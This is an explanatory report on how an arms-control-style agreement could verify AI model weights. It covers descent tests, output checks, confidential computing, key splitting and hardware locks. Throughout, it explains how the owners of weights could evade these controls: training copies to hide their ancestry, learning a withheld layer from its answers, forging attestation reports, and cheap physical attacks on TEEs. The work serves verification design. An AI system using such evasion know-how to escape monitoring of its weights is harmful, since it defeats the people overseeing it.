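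Thakur and Khoury designed their test to detect related models even after someone has disguised the weights by reordering or rescaling neurons. The test multiplies together the tensors on either side of a layer's neurons, which cancels out those changes. It then subtracts a pattern that the product has in all trained networks of this type, and compares what is left. In two sets of small models, with 97 pairs in total, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Three known descendants of Llama 2 scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336 out of a possible 1, and none of seven unrelated models with the same architecture scored above 0.0004. CodeLlama, the lowest scorer of the three, had undergone a lot of further training. Shuffling neurons left the test's scores essentially unchanged but removed more than 93% of the signal from a simpler comparison of weights.

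An owner can still attack this test directly. In an experiment on small networks that were not language models, Thakur and Khoury trained a copy to hide its ancestry. The copy lost 1.5% of its performance when its score was lowered to the detection threshold, and 12% when the score was lowered reliably below it. A party running a secret research project might well accept a loss of 1.5%. Nobody knows how much performance a large language model would lose.

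Setting the threshold is harder for the largest models. The test needs unrelated models of the same architecture for comparison, and with *n* of them it can guarantee only that the false-match rate is at most 1/(*n* + 1), or one in eight with seven models. The actual rate may be far lower because the gap in scores was so wide, but nobody will train several unrelated trillion-parameter models to check.

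*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a way around this and tests it on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. One of its tests measures how well two models match, then repeats the measurement with one model's neurons shuffled. If the models are unrelated, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can be as low as 1%, meaning that unrelated models would produce such a strong match at most 1% of the time. An owner who has already shuffled the neurons can spoil this comparison, so the paper also includes a more robust test.

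Other researchers reduce a model to a fingerprint, a compact set of measurements that should stay similar when the weights change. *SELF* (2025) assumes an uncooperative owner who fine-tunes a copy of Llama 2 either to escape detection or to make it look like an unrelated Qwen model. When the owner tried only to escape detection, the fingerprint stayed close to the original's even after fine-tuning badly damaged the model. *FNF* (2026) deals with owners who change the number of layers, which makes most fingerprints impossible to compare.

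*EverTracer* (2025) tests a fingerprint in models that were pruned, merged or fine-tuned after it was added. The fingerprint is meant to help owners recognise stolen models, and they have to add it before the theft. It is much less useful when the owner is the suspect, because the owner can keep a copy without it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks from 2025 that defeated fingerprints researchers had thought were robust, so fingerprints may not keep working against other opponents either.

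No comparison of weights can detect distillation, in which the owner trains a new model from random numbers to imitate the registered one. The new model inherits behaviour but no weights. Distilled models scored 0.002 in Thakur and Khoury's test, about the same as unrelated models. A test based on behaviour might do better. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often two models give the same output and checks whether the rate is higher than for unrelated models. The test is designed for fine-tuned models and similar descendants, which change only slightly, so it may not work as well for distilled ones. Distillation does require a training run, though, which is harder to hide than copying a file.

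### Checking outputs against a registered model

A verifier may also want to know whether a registered model really produced the text in an operator's log. The verifier can rerun the model on the same input, but honest reruns often produce different text. Chips round their results after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That small difference can change the next word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next token, and produced 80 different texts.

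Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, allow for rounding by comparing only the largest values in the model's last layer. The server records the top 128 once every 32 tokens. The verifier then runs the finished text through the model in a single pass and checks whether the values are close enough. In their tests, this always detected a different model, an altered prompt or a change from 32-bit to 16-bit calculation. The difference between 16-bit and 8-bit was much smaller, and they think the method might separate those reliably only on matching equipment.

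A bigger weakness is that the method doesn't show which model wrote the text. An operator could have an unregistered model write a research plan, run it through the registered model to get the right values, and log the plan as the registered model's work. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a smaller model writes the text and a larger one supplies the values.

Karvonen and colleagues largely close this gap by controlling the random choices. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the operator has to use a seed that the verifier knows, the registered model's output for each input is almost fully determined. When the verifier repeated the calculation, more than 98% of tokens matched, and the rest usually had only two or three possible values. The method identified a 4-bit version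 of a model almost perfectly from 300 tokens, but it was less sensitive when the operator and verifier used different chips. The conference version of *DiFR* points out that a verifier can check any logged request later, as long as both sides have synchronised their seeds.

*A system overview* aims for exact repetition, which its author has demonstrated on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The operator would log the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and how many requests it processed at once. The verifier could then reproduce the rounding as well. Exact repetition would leave less room for an operator to hide stolen weights in small variations in the output.

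All these checks require the verifier to have a trusted machine that can load the secret weights. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that requirement. The owner computes a proof that the model with a given commitment produced a given output, and the verifier checks the proof without seeing the weights. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) and *NANOZK* report much faster proofs than earlier systems, though on small models.

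| Method | Models tested | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | Four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters | No errors in telling them apart on 2,000 prompts | 258 bytes per 32 tokens; checking is up to 100 times faster than writing the text |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Several, including Llama 3.1 8B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model | AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit versions, where 1 is perfect | Nothing extra for the operator; the verifier re-runs a sample |
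| Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | Mathematical proof | 174 and 86 tokens a minute to prove; 1 to 3.7 seconds to check |
| *NANOZK* | Models the size of GPT-2 | Chance of accepting a false proof below 10^-37 | 43 seconds to prove; 0.023 seconds to check |

Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines. One research agent working at 30 tokens a second produces 1,800 tokens a minute, so their rate is just enough to keep up with a single agent if it runs on a model hundreds of times smaller than Mistral Large 4.

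Estimates for larger models vary widely. Ong and colleagues calculate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need 18 days to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model produced a 2,000-token answer. Their estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for each token. *A system overview* instead gives 803 seconds as the time for one pass over 2,048 tokens. If a single pass over the finished text is enough, the same proof would take about 13 minutes.

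A verifier can check a random sample of the logged outputs instead of all of them. By the 3/*n* rule, if 1,000 random checks turn up no mismatch, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the logged outputs are false. But in a workforce of 30,000 agents, 0.3% of the output is still the work of 90 agents.

### Copies that nobody can query

Every check described here requires the verifier to receive an attestation report from the machine that runs the model, read its weights, or see its outputs. The verifier can do none of these for a machine in an undeclared building.

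A register could help if an intelligence agency or a whistleblower obtained a drive from such a building. A matching hash would show that the drive held an exact copy of a declared model, and a test of descent might identify an altered copy. The owner would then struggle to deny where the model came from, but could still claim it was stolen. Until someone finds the drive, no one can tell from the register that another copy exists.

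## How can weights be encrypted so that only approved chips can run them?

Encryption could make a hidden drive useless even if nobody ever finds it. Anyone can copy an encrypted file, but a machine can't run the model in it without the key that decrypts the weights. If only approved chips can obtain that key, the machines in the undeclared building have a terabyte of data they can't use. A key is even easier to copy than a model, since a common type is only 32 bytes long, but a key service can send it directly to a chip, so no person ever has to handle it.

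Chips currently have to decrypt the weights before using them. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers, would avoid this. However, in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs judge it too immature for AI inference at the scale and speed required. Existing systems instead decrypt the weights inside a TEE, an approach called confidential computing. Nvidia offers it to AI companies whose customers want to run a proprietary model on their own machines. The weights arrive encrypted, and Nvidia promises that the company supplying the model keeps exclusive control of them.

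### One loading, step by step

Suppose a developer sends a model to another company's data centre. The machine there has a CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs its software, and several GPUs, which do the model's arithmetic. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps from attestation to key release, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic add details about how the key is sent.

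1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, with a policy that lists the conditions for releasing it. It also builds and signs the software that will run the model, packaged as a virtual machine. Anyone who copies the encrypted file from a disk or a network now gets nothing usable. This step has no effect on unencrypted copies that already exist.
2. The operator switches the GPUs to confidential mode and starts the virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the operator's own system software can't read it, and hashes the software as it starts. These hashes are called measurements. If the operator has altered the software, they will differ from the ones in the policy.
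3. An attestation service asks for reports. The CPU signs one on its measurements, and each GPU signs one on its hardware, firmware and settings. The signatures and a fresh random number show that the reports are new and come from genuine chips, as long as the signing keys are still secret.
4. The service compares the reports with the policy. It rejects unexpected software or firmware, a disabled security feature, a withdrawn certificate, or a GPU in the wrong mode. The key service also confirms who is asking.
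5. The key service sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open. The virtual machine has created a temporary pair of keys and put the public one in its report. The key service uses it to encrypt the weights key, and only the matching private key, which stays in protected memory, can decrypt the result. Someone who forwards a genuine report from another machine receives a key they can't use.
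6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted connection. The model starts answering requests. The operator can still turn the machine off, but can't read the weights with ordinary administrative tools.

The key service needs reports from both the CPU and the GPU. If it checked only the CPU, a genuine virtual machine could send the decrypted weights to a GPU in ordinary mode, where the operator might be able to read them. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that a GPU's software and firmware never have access to its signing key.

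Attestation reports may not cover the weights. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI inference, says that attestation shows which code and settings were present when the machine started, but the weights usually load from a disk afterwards. They need a separate check, so the approved software could compare their hash with the register as it decrypts them.

Matching measurements also do not mean that the software is safe. If the approved program contains a function for exporting weights, the machine will pass every check and still export them. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists other dangers that the system does not protect against, including flaws in the inference software, a corrupt administrator at the key service and physical attack.

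An agreement would need a stricter policy than most businesses need. A business may accept any genuine Nvidia chip running the right software, but the undeclared building could be full of genuine Nvidia chips. The policy would have to list individual chips, which is possible because each has its own signing key. Inspectors would also have to know that those chips were still in the declared data centre, since a chip keeps its key when someone moves it.

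### The design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic

*Confidential Inference Systems*, by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, presents design principles rather than a product. A system can use them to hide users' requests from whoever runs the model, to hide the weights from whoever runs the machine, or to do both.

The program that decrypts the weights should be a generic loader that works with many models and contains no secrets, so that everyone can read its code. Reading the code is not enough, because whoever compiles it could add a hidden function. The developer could use one to reveal users' data, and the operator could use one to reveal the weights.

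The most thorough remedy is a reproducible build. One party compiles the program and publishes the result, the others compile the same code independently, and they compare the files. Any difference means that someone used different code or tools. This would suit rival states because neither has to trust the other's compiler or laboratory. However, getting every step to produce identical files takes work. The loader also depends on outside software, such as programming-language tools, any of which could contain a flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing everything the loader doesn't need.

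The key service can sit in three places:

- A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient. But someone who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy, give themselves access and decrypt the weights.
- A key service on the developer's own machine avoids that risk. The developer then has to build it securely and get it to check attestation reports correctly, which is difficult engineering.
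- A key service inside the TEE can create the key there and never let it out. This is hard to build on some existing systems, because the TEE may have nowhere permanent to store a key.

The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, the top two of which are meant to withstand attackers up to the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret these two levels as effectively requiring the third arrangement. At those levels, RAND also wants TEEs that resist physical attack.

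For especially risky models, the design suggests keeping the key service disconnected except when a machine needs to load the weights. It also recommends logging every use of the key. A verifier could compare that log with the declared loadings, and any request that matches no declared loading would need an explanation. However, the log doesn't show how long a machine keeps the key or what it does with the weights.

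### Who is protected from whom

Some confidential AI products protect customers' data but not model weights. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service called Model Vault that runs models for business customers. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company added confidential computing so that neither it nor the cloud provider could see customers' data. Cohere's *Security Model* explains that a company that supplies the computers can ordinarily read anything in their memory. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the models, so that auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak customers' data. These measures would do little to help an inspector find hidden copies of weights.

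The Weight Custody Manifest is a closer match. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released it in September 2026 as an open standard for developers who send their weights to other people's machines. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said it "protects the model from the customer" (Help Net Security, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

A manifest is a signed file that accompanies the encrypted weights. It identifies them and lists the approved software measurements and the reports the chips must provide. The model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key service, both sign it. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique explains that the key service must hold its own record of which manifest is valid. Otherwise, a customer could write a lenient policy, sign it and present it with the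 request.

The standard also requires a machine that has received the key to renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to do so, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. An agreement could use this rule to limit the damage if a state expelled its inspectors. With renewal every six hours, the state could run the model for at most six more hours, provided that the software obeyed and the operator couldn't stop its clock. Siddique warns that developers have to connect these rules to the program serving the model and to a suitable source of time. Marking a key as deleted in code does not prove that it has gone from memory.

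According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE carried out the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers rented from Microsoft and Google. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce those tests. The much simpler public demonstration runs the key service and the machine requesting the key as one ordinary program, with invented attestation reports and a placeholder instead of a real key. The program released the placeholder when Siddique ran it with an approved measurement, but withheld it after he changed the measurement.

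The reference software passes all 91 cases in the accompanying test suite. The cases cover signatures, key release, the rules for a running machine and the ancestry of derived models, but not the cryptographic checks on GPU reports. Siddique calls the result a self-test, not an independent certification, and the specification hasn't reached version 1.0. The demonstration shows that the rules work as written, but a developer would have to test the real hardware separately before relying on it.

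| System | Status in autumn 2026 | What it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's reference architecture | Working chips and a published blueprint | The developer's weights and the customer's data | The customer and machine operator can't see the weights; the developer can't see the data |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Published principles | Weights, users' data, or both | The machine operator, and the other parties |
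| Cohere's Model Vault | Commercial service | The customer's data | Cohere and the cloud provider |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Preview for developers | The developer's weights | The customer who runs the model |

None of the four treats the owner of the weights as the person who might leak them.

### Does it work on models of this size?

The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU with full confidential computing, and Nvidia counts its Rubin chips as the third generation. Mistral Large 4 needs at least eight H100s, so protection has to cover several chips and the links between them.

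H100s and H200s do this only partly. They have a mode in which several GPUs serve one protected virtual machine, but according to Nvidia's release notes, the data passing between the GPUs is not encrypted, so someone with physical access to the links might be able to read it. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the links and supports up to eight GPUs together. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB of memory, enough to hold the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 and leave almost 500 GB for working memory.

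Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* also requires every GPU in the server to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine when running software packages called containers in this way. So an operator can't protect four of a server's GPUs and use the other four normally.

Nvidia measured how much confidential mode slows its B300 chips when they run Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters. Across seven levels of demand and two input lengths, the mode reduced tokens per second by 1% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%. Only two of the 14 combinations lost 2% or less, although Nvidia's headline figure is 98% of normal performance.

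Independent results vary much more. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested servers with eight H200s and eight B300s for Tinfoil, which runs every model it sells in this mode. With software adapted to confidential computing, the delay between tokens rose by as little as 1%. With an unadapted version of vLLM, a popular inference program, the delay rose by about 30% when the chips were busy and more than doubled when they had few requests. Most of these figures come from a single run. Nvidia also used adapted software, so its results are broadly consistent with these.

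The GPU still does its arithmetic at full speed, and the extra time comes from moving data. Normally a GPU reads directly from the computer's main memory. In confidential mode it isn't allowed to, so the CPU encrypts each piece of data and copies it to a shared area, and the GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it.

The slowdown is greatest for small commands, such as those the CPU sends to start each calculation on the GPU. On a B300, the time to issue one rose from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. Generating one token can take a thousand of these commands. If the CPU issued each separately, they would add almost 19 milliseconds per token, more than half of the 33 milliseconds an agent expects a token to take. Inference programs avoid most of this delay by recording the whole series of commands on the GPU and replaying it with one instruction. Verma and Drean found that turning off this shortcut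 in vLLM added 25 to 35 percentage points to the slowdown.

GPUs that share a model also exchange partial results many times for every token. On the B300s, each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer would take about two milliseconds longer per token. The delay was almost as long on the H200s, which don't encrypt these exchanges, so encryption can't be the main cause. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to setup work in Nvidia's firmware, which only Nvidia can inspect or improve.

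Loading also takes longer, but it happens rarely. The route from main memory to a B300 that is normally fastest carries 55.7 GB a second. In confidential mode it carries only 4 to 11 GB a second, while a normally slower route carries 15. At those speeds, the 1,050 GB of Mistral Large 4 would load in 70 seconds to a little over four minutes, compared with 19 seconds without encryption.

These slowdowns would hardly deter a state that wanted an agreement. The 30,000 agents need about 520 GB300s without encryption. They would need around 540 at Nvidia's average slowdown, and about 680 even if every token took 30% longer. The more-than-doubled delays occur when chips have little to do, and a large workforce of agents would keep them busy.

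Training slows down more. Verma and Drean measured the slowdown for two models on one server, with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model and chips | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | 18.0% slower | 32.3% slower |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | 21.0% slower | 29.7% slower |

LoRA loses more speed because each step involves less arithmetic but nearly as much coordination between the chips. If training a large model from scratch lost 21% of its speed, a 60-day run would take 76 days. This is only a rough estimate, because these tests used eight chips in one server, while Mistral used thousands across many servers.

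### Chips that never release plain weights

The slowdown in training matters because developers normally train a model without encryption, so they have the plain weights on their own disks before they encrypt the finished model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention two ways to keep the weights of a very dangerous model even from its owner. The owner can secure the training servers as well as possible and destroy the plain weights once it has an encrypted copy, or it can train the model inside a TEE from the start. An agreement could not rely on the first method, because nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file.

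Current chips support the second only if the operator cooperates. The operator can turn off confidential mode, and the same GPU will then train a model in the ordinary way and write unencrypted weights to any disk. The GPU's attestation report would show that the mode was off, but only if someone requested the report.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to build chips that enforce agreed rules even if the operator objects. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes adding a guarantee processor to an AI chip, along with a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. The guarantee processor, whose design would be open to audit, monitors how the chip is used and checks whether that follows the rules. In the version that offers most control, it has direct access to the chip's data paths. The guarantees are "flexible" because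 the parties could update the rules without replacing the hardware.

A rule could require approved chips to encrypt any weights that leave them, so that the developer never has an unencrypted copy to hide. The developer would start training on a group of these chips, which would generate the random initial weights and a shared key. The chips would encrypt everything they send each other and every checkpoint they save. The developer could store the checkpoints, copy them and send them anywhere, but only chips with the key could load them. Before the finished model could run in another data centre, chips in the first would check attestation reports from the chips there and then send those chips the key.

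The rule needs an exception, because a model that could send out only encrypted data would be useless. Chips have to release the text that the model writes, and a dishonest developer could try to hide pieces of the weights in it. The guarantee processor would therefore have to limit how much unencrypted data leaves the chip, including the measurements engineers use to monitor training. Engineers often examine weights directly when a run goes wrong, and under this rule they would have to use an approved program that returns only summaries.

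Some of the necessary parts already exist. Verma and Drean found that Blackwell GPUs kept 89% of their normal speed when exchanging large amounts of encrypted data, so encrypting all traffic between chips within one server looks practical. Existing data-centre GPUs lack a guarantee processor that the operator can't switch off and an enclosure that withstands someone with a laboratory and plenty of time. Manufacturers would have to add both to a new generation of chips, and rival states would have to verify that the chips matched the published design. Comparing a finished chip with its design is harder than checking software, which can be compiled a second time and compared.

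The main objection is that the rule would bind only new chips. Millions of older GPUs could still train models without encryption, but they could not run a model that had existed only inside FlexHEG chips. A party that wanted a hidden copy of its best model would have to retrain it on old hardware, which takes far more chips than running a copy. The rule would protect only models trained entirely under it, because earlier models would still have unencrypted copies.

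### Weights built into a chip

A manufacturer could also build the weights into a chip's circuits. The chip would run only that model and have no weights file to copy. Inspectors could then account for copies of the model much as they account for plutonium, by counting the chips that left the factory and checking whether any are missing.

The start-up Taalas has built a chip of this kind for commercial reasons. Its circuits contain the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Chips with fixed weights can be very fast because they don't spend time and energy fetching weights from memory. At the same 8 billion parameters per chip, Mistral Large 4 would take about 131 chips.

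The strongest objection to fixed chips is that nobody can change the model. Mistral's reinforcement learning on Large 4 took three weeks, whereas designing and manufacturing a chip takes months. A developer would have to replace all its hardware to use each new version. Fixed chips might suit a model that many people use unchanged for a long time, but the models that matter most for AI research are the newest. The factory also needs the weights to make the chip, so a file that could run on ordinary GPUs exists somewhere at least until production begins.

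### One layer kept at a monitored centre

Scher and Thiergart's speculative scheme would tie a model to a place instead of a chip. A model runs its layers in order, each turning one list of numbers into another. Most layers could run anywhere, but one would exist only in a monitored data centre. A machine elsewhere would run the earlier layers, send the resulting numbers to the centre, receive the missing layer's output, and run the remaining layers. The centre could count every token and stop serving anyone who broke the rules.

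The data involved is small. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each layer passes on 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits. Distance is a bigger problem. The model has to finish one token before starting the next, so every token needs a trip to the centre and back. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, an agent gets at most 20 tokens a second, however fast its own chips are. A site can run many agents at once, so the scheme would slow individual agents more than it would reduce the total amount of work done.

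The scheme's main weakness is that users can learn the missing layer from its answers, because each request gives them an input and the correct output. If the layer were linear, so that each output was a weighted sum of the inputs, 4,096 suitably varied examples would be enough to work out every weight, apart from rounding errors. At 20 tokens a second, collecting them would take less than three and a half minutes. Real layers are not linear, and their output also depends on earlier tokens, so a user would need many more examples and would get only an approximation. But training one layer out of 32 to imitate known answers is far easier than training a whole model. The centre could watch for suspicious requests, although ordinary use also produces examples. A developer that had kept its own copy of the layer could use that instead.

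### Models altered to suit particular chips

The last approach changes the weights so that the model runs badly on the wrong hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford et al., 2024) investigates two ways to do this. One makes a model incompatible with quantisation, so it can't run efficiently on machines that depend on low precision. The other ties the model's operation to features of a particular chip, such as how many clock cycles it needs for an arithmetic operation. The paper reports that the locks add very little computation or delay on the intended hardware.

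Quantisation is a good target because low-precision formats handle extreme values badly. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If a block of weights runs from −100 to 100, those values are about 13 apart, and any weight between −6 and 6 may be rounded to the same number. A few deliberately large weights can therefore erase the differences between all the small ones in their block, while the model still works at full precision.

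Such a lock would make a hidden copy of Mistral Large 4 more expensive to run, but not prohibitively so. If the model worked only at 16 bits, its weights would take up 2,100 GB and need 27 H100s, which in practice means four eight-GPU servers instead of two. The lock would rule out running the copy on a desktop computer, but it probably wouldn't stop a state that can already hide two servers.

Clifford and colleagues aim to make unauthorised use inconvenient, which could discourage a thief who wants a free model. But the model's developer can avoid the lock, because it has to make the locked version from an unlocked one and can put the unlocked one on the drive.

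## Does the encryption hold when the model's owner is the one being checked?

Encryption has the same weakness as the quantisation lock, because the developer has the unprotected version first. Even if the developer encrypts the finished model and gives the key to a verifier, any earlier checkpoint it saved unencrypted will still run on any suitable machine. Encryption can tie a model to approved chips only if the weights have never existed in readable form anywhere else.

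### Encrypting from the first checkpoint

A plaintext copy from early in training is less useful than a late one, because the owner has to do more of the training in secret. Training Mistral Large 4 took about 60 days on 3,800 chips. If its developer had switched on encryption after *d* days and kept the last plaintext checkpoint, finishing the run elsewhere would have taken 3,800 × (60 − *d*) chip-days. The table shows how long that would take a hidden site with 520 chips, the number that could run 30,000 agents, if those chips trained as efficiently as Mistral's.

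| Encryption begins | Training left to do | Time on 520 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 228,000 chip-days | 438 days |
| After 30 days | 114,000 chip-days | 219 days |
| After 50 days | 38,000 chip-days | 73 days |
| After 59 days | 3,800 chip-days | 7 days |

The owner might not finish the training run. Training usually improves a model fastest at the beginning, so a checkpoint from day 50 may be nearly as capable as one from day 60. Encryption that begins late in the run therefore protects very little.

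Every server in a training run has to be protected, because one in ordinary mode could leak the model if the others sent it the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the attestation reports and encrypted links needed to protect one server. For a cluster of 3,800 GPUs with eight in each server, the verifier would have to check 3,800 GPU reports and 475 CPU reports, one per server, before training began. It would also have to check a server again whenever technicians repaired or restarted it. Traffic between servers would need encryption too.

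The software may be harder to control than the machines. Researchers change their training code constantly, and every change to the measured software alters the attestation reports. The verifier could approve each new version, which would slow the research and might reveal trade secrets. Or the approved software could run the researchers' code in a compartment that cannot write plaintext to a disk or network.

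The scheme cannot cover copies made before it began, including copies of models older than the agreement. Those copies matter less as newer models overtake them, so the scheme would become more useful over time. But an owner could also use an old copy to help train a new model on hidden chips. The owner could also collect the finished encrypted model's answers for distillation, since they still leave the model as plaintext.

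### Who should hold the key?

A developer that holds the key to its own model can decrypt the weights, so encryption protects them from thieves but does not restrict the developer.

Giving the key to the verifier solves that problem, but the verifier may be a rival state that wants the model. Such a rival would still need the encrypted file, so the developer would have to guard that file almost as carefully as the unencrypted weights. The verifier could also stop the model from running by refusing to send the key.

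The parties could instead split the key. In the simplest version, each picks a random 256-bit number, and an approved chip combines the two into a key. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key. The chip has to create the key, because a developer that generated it and then split it could keep a complete copy.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method in 1979, in which any *k* of *n* holders can recover a key. When *k* is 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line rises by 5 at each step. The three holders get the points (1, 12), (2, 17) and (3, 22). Any two of them can draw the line and read off 7. A holder who has only (1, 12) learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large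 numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, and they use a curve instead of a line when *k* is larger than 2.

| Who holds the key | Who could decrypt the weights alone | Who could stop the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer |
| Verifier | The verifier, if it gets the encrypted file | The verifier |
| Developer and verifier, both needed | Nobody | Either |
| Developer, verifier and a third party, any two needed | Nobody | Nobody, by withholding a share |

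The last arrangement looks best in the table, but it allows the developer and the third party to decrypt the model without the verifier. Every choice of *k* and *n* either lets the other parties release the key without the verifier, perhaps to the hidden building, or lets the verifier block every release and so shut the model down. A neutral third party helps only as long as both sides trust it.

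A verifier could put serious pressure on a country by withholding the key. Suppose the country's hospitals and banks depend on an encrypted model, and the verifier stops approving it during a quarrel over tariffs. If machines have to renew their permission every six hours, the model will be unavailable everywhere within that time. Permission that lasts 30 days would give the country a month to negotiate or switch to another model, but also a month to use the model unsupervised after expelling inspectors. Even without renewals, a machine needs the key again whenever it restarts. If a random 1% of servers restarted each day, about a quarter would be out of service after 30 days.

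Full encryption also leaves the developer with no plaintext backup, so accidentally losing the key destroys the model. If the key is split into two shares and both are needed, losing either one could waste two months of training on thousands of chips. Each holder would need a well-protected backup of their share, which gives thieves another target.

The parties could compromise by agreeing in advance when the verifier may refuse approval, and by leaving routine approvals to an on-site machine that both have locked and can inspect. The machine would keep sending the key to listed chips until both parties, or an arbitrator, ordered it to stop. This would make it harder for the verifier to use the key as leverage, but it would also remove the verifier's quickest response to a violation.

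However the parties divide the key, a chip has to reassemble it to run the model. They all depend on that chip being genuine.

### The companies that vouch for the chips

When a manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip, it also signs a certificate for the key to show that it belongs to a genuine product. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify such a key can produce valid attestation reports without having a chip. A program on an ordinary computer could then impersonate an approved chip and request the key that decrypts the weights, and the key service would record a normal release to an approved chip.

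AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which vouch for most of the hardware discussed here, are all American. If the United States were being inspected, China would have to believe that the US government could not make any of them sign a false certificate. If China were being inspected and used the same chips, it would have to worry that they contained a hidden way to steal its models. With Chinese-made chips, the two countries would swap these concerns. Gloria Z thinks states would probably not accept a scheme that relied only on manufacturers from one country.

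A manufacturer could also fail its customers without meaning to. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system for protecting virtual machines, says users have to trust AMD to keep back doors out of the silicon, protect its root keys, write firmware without exploitable flaws and distribute authentic certificates. A foreign intelligence service that stole a root key could forge reports without AMD's knowledge. *A system overview* says rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to withstand foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

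Inspectors could reduce this dependence by recording each chip's public key when the chip is installed and accepting no other key for it later. The manufacturer could not then certify a second key for a listed chip. However, Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a CPU's attestation keys change whenever its trusted firmware is updated, so inspectors would have to record them again. The manufacturer might also have kept a copy of the original secret. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions as a possible solution. These circuits derive a key from tiny accidental differences between chips, so the manufacturer doesn't have to choose or store the key.

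A key service can also receive a genuine report and still send data to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures websites. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented attacks in which a user checks a legitimate server but encrypts data for a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp, among other products. A key service with the same flaw could check an approved machine and send the key to a different one.

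### Attacks on the hardware

*AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the system also relies on whoever houses the machine not to attack its hardware. In a commercial cloud, one company usually houses the machine and runs the software that manages it. Customers therefore trust the company not to tamper with the hardware, even though they don't trust it to keep out of their data. That trust makes little sense when the company being checked houses the machine.

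Researchers published three inexpensive physical attacks in autumn 2025 and a fourth in September 2026. They affect Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Access to protected memory |
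| WireTap | SGX | About $1,000 | Protected data, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines |
| DDRop | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Control of protected virtual machines and forged reports on TDX; less on SEV-SNP |

The costs of Battering RAM and WireTap come from The Hacker News (2025). Both attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on the newest servers, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes. Its discoverers also showed that stolen CPU keys could defeat Nvidia's protection for GPUs, according to a separate report by The Hacker News (2025). The published attacks took keys from CPUs, not GPUs, but the CPU decrypts the weights first, so a compromised CPU exposes the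 model even if the GPUs are secure.

The owner of a data centre is well placed to use such attacks. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that DDRop requires control of the server's software and brief physical access, and the owner has both. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that attack leaves no trace. *A system overview* adds that attackers can practise on replicas and would use only methods that worked reliably on them.

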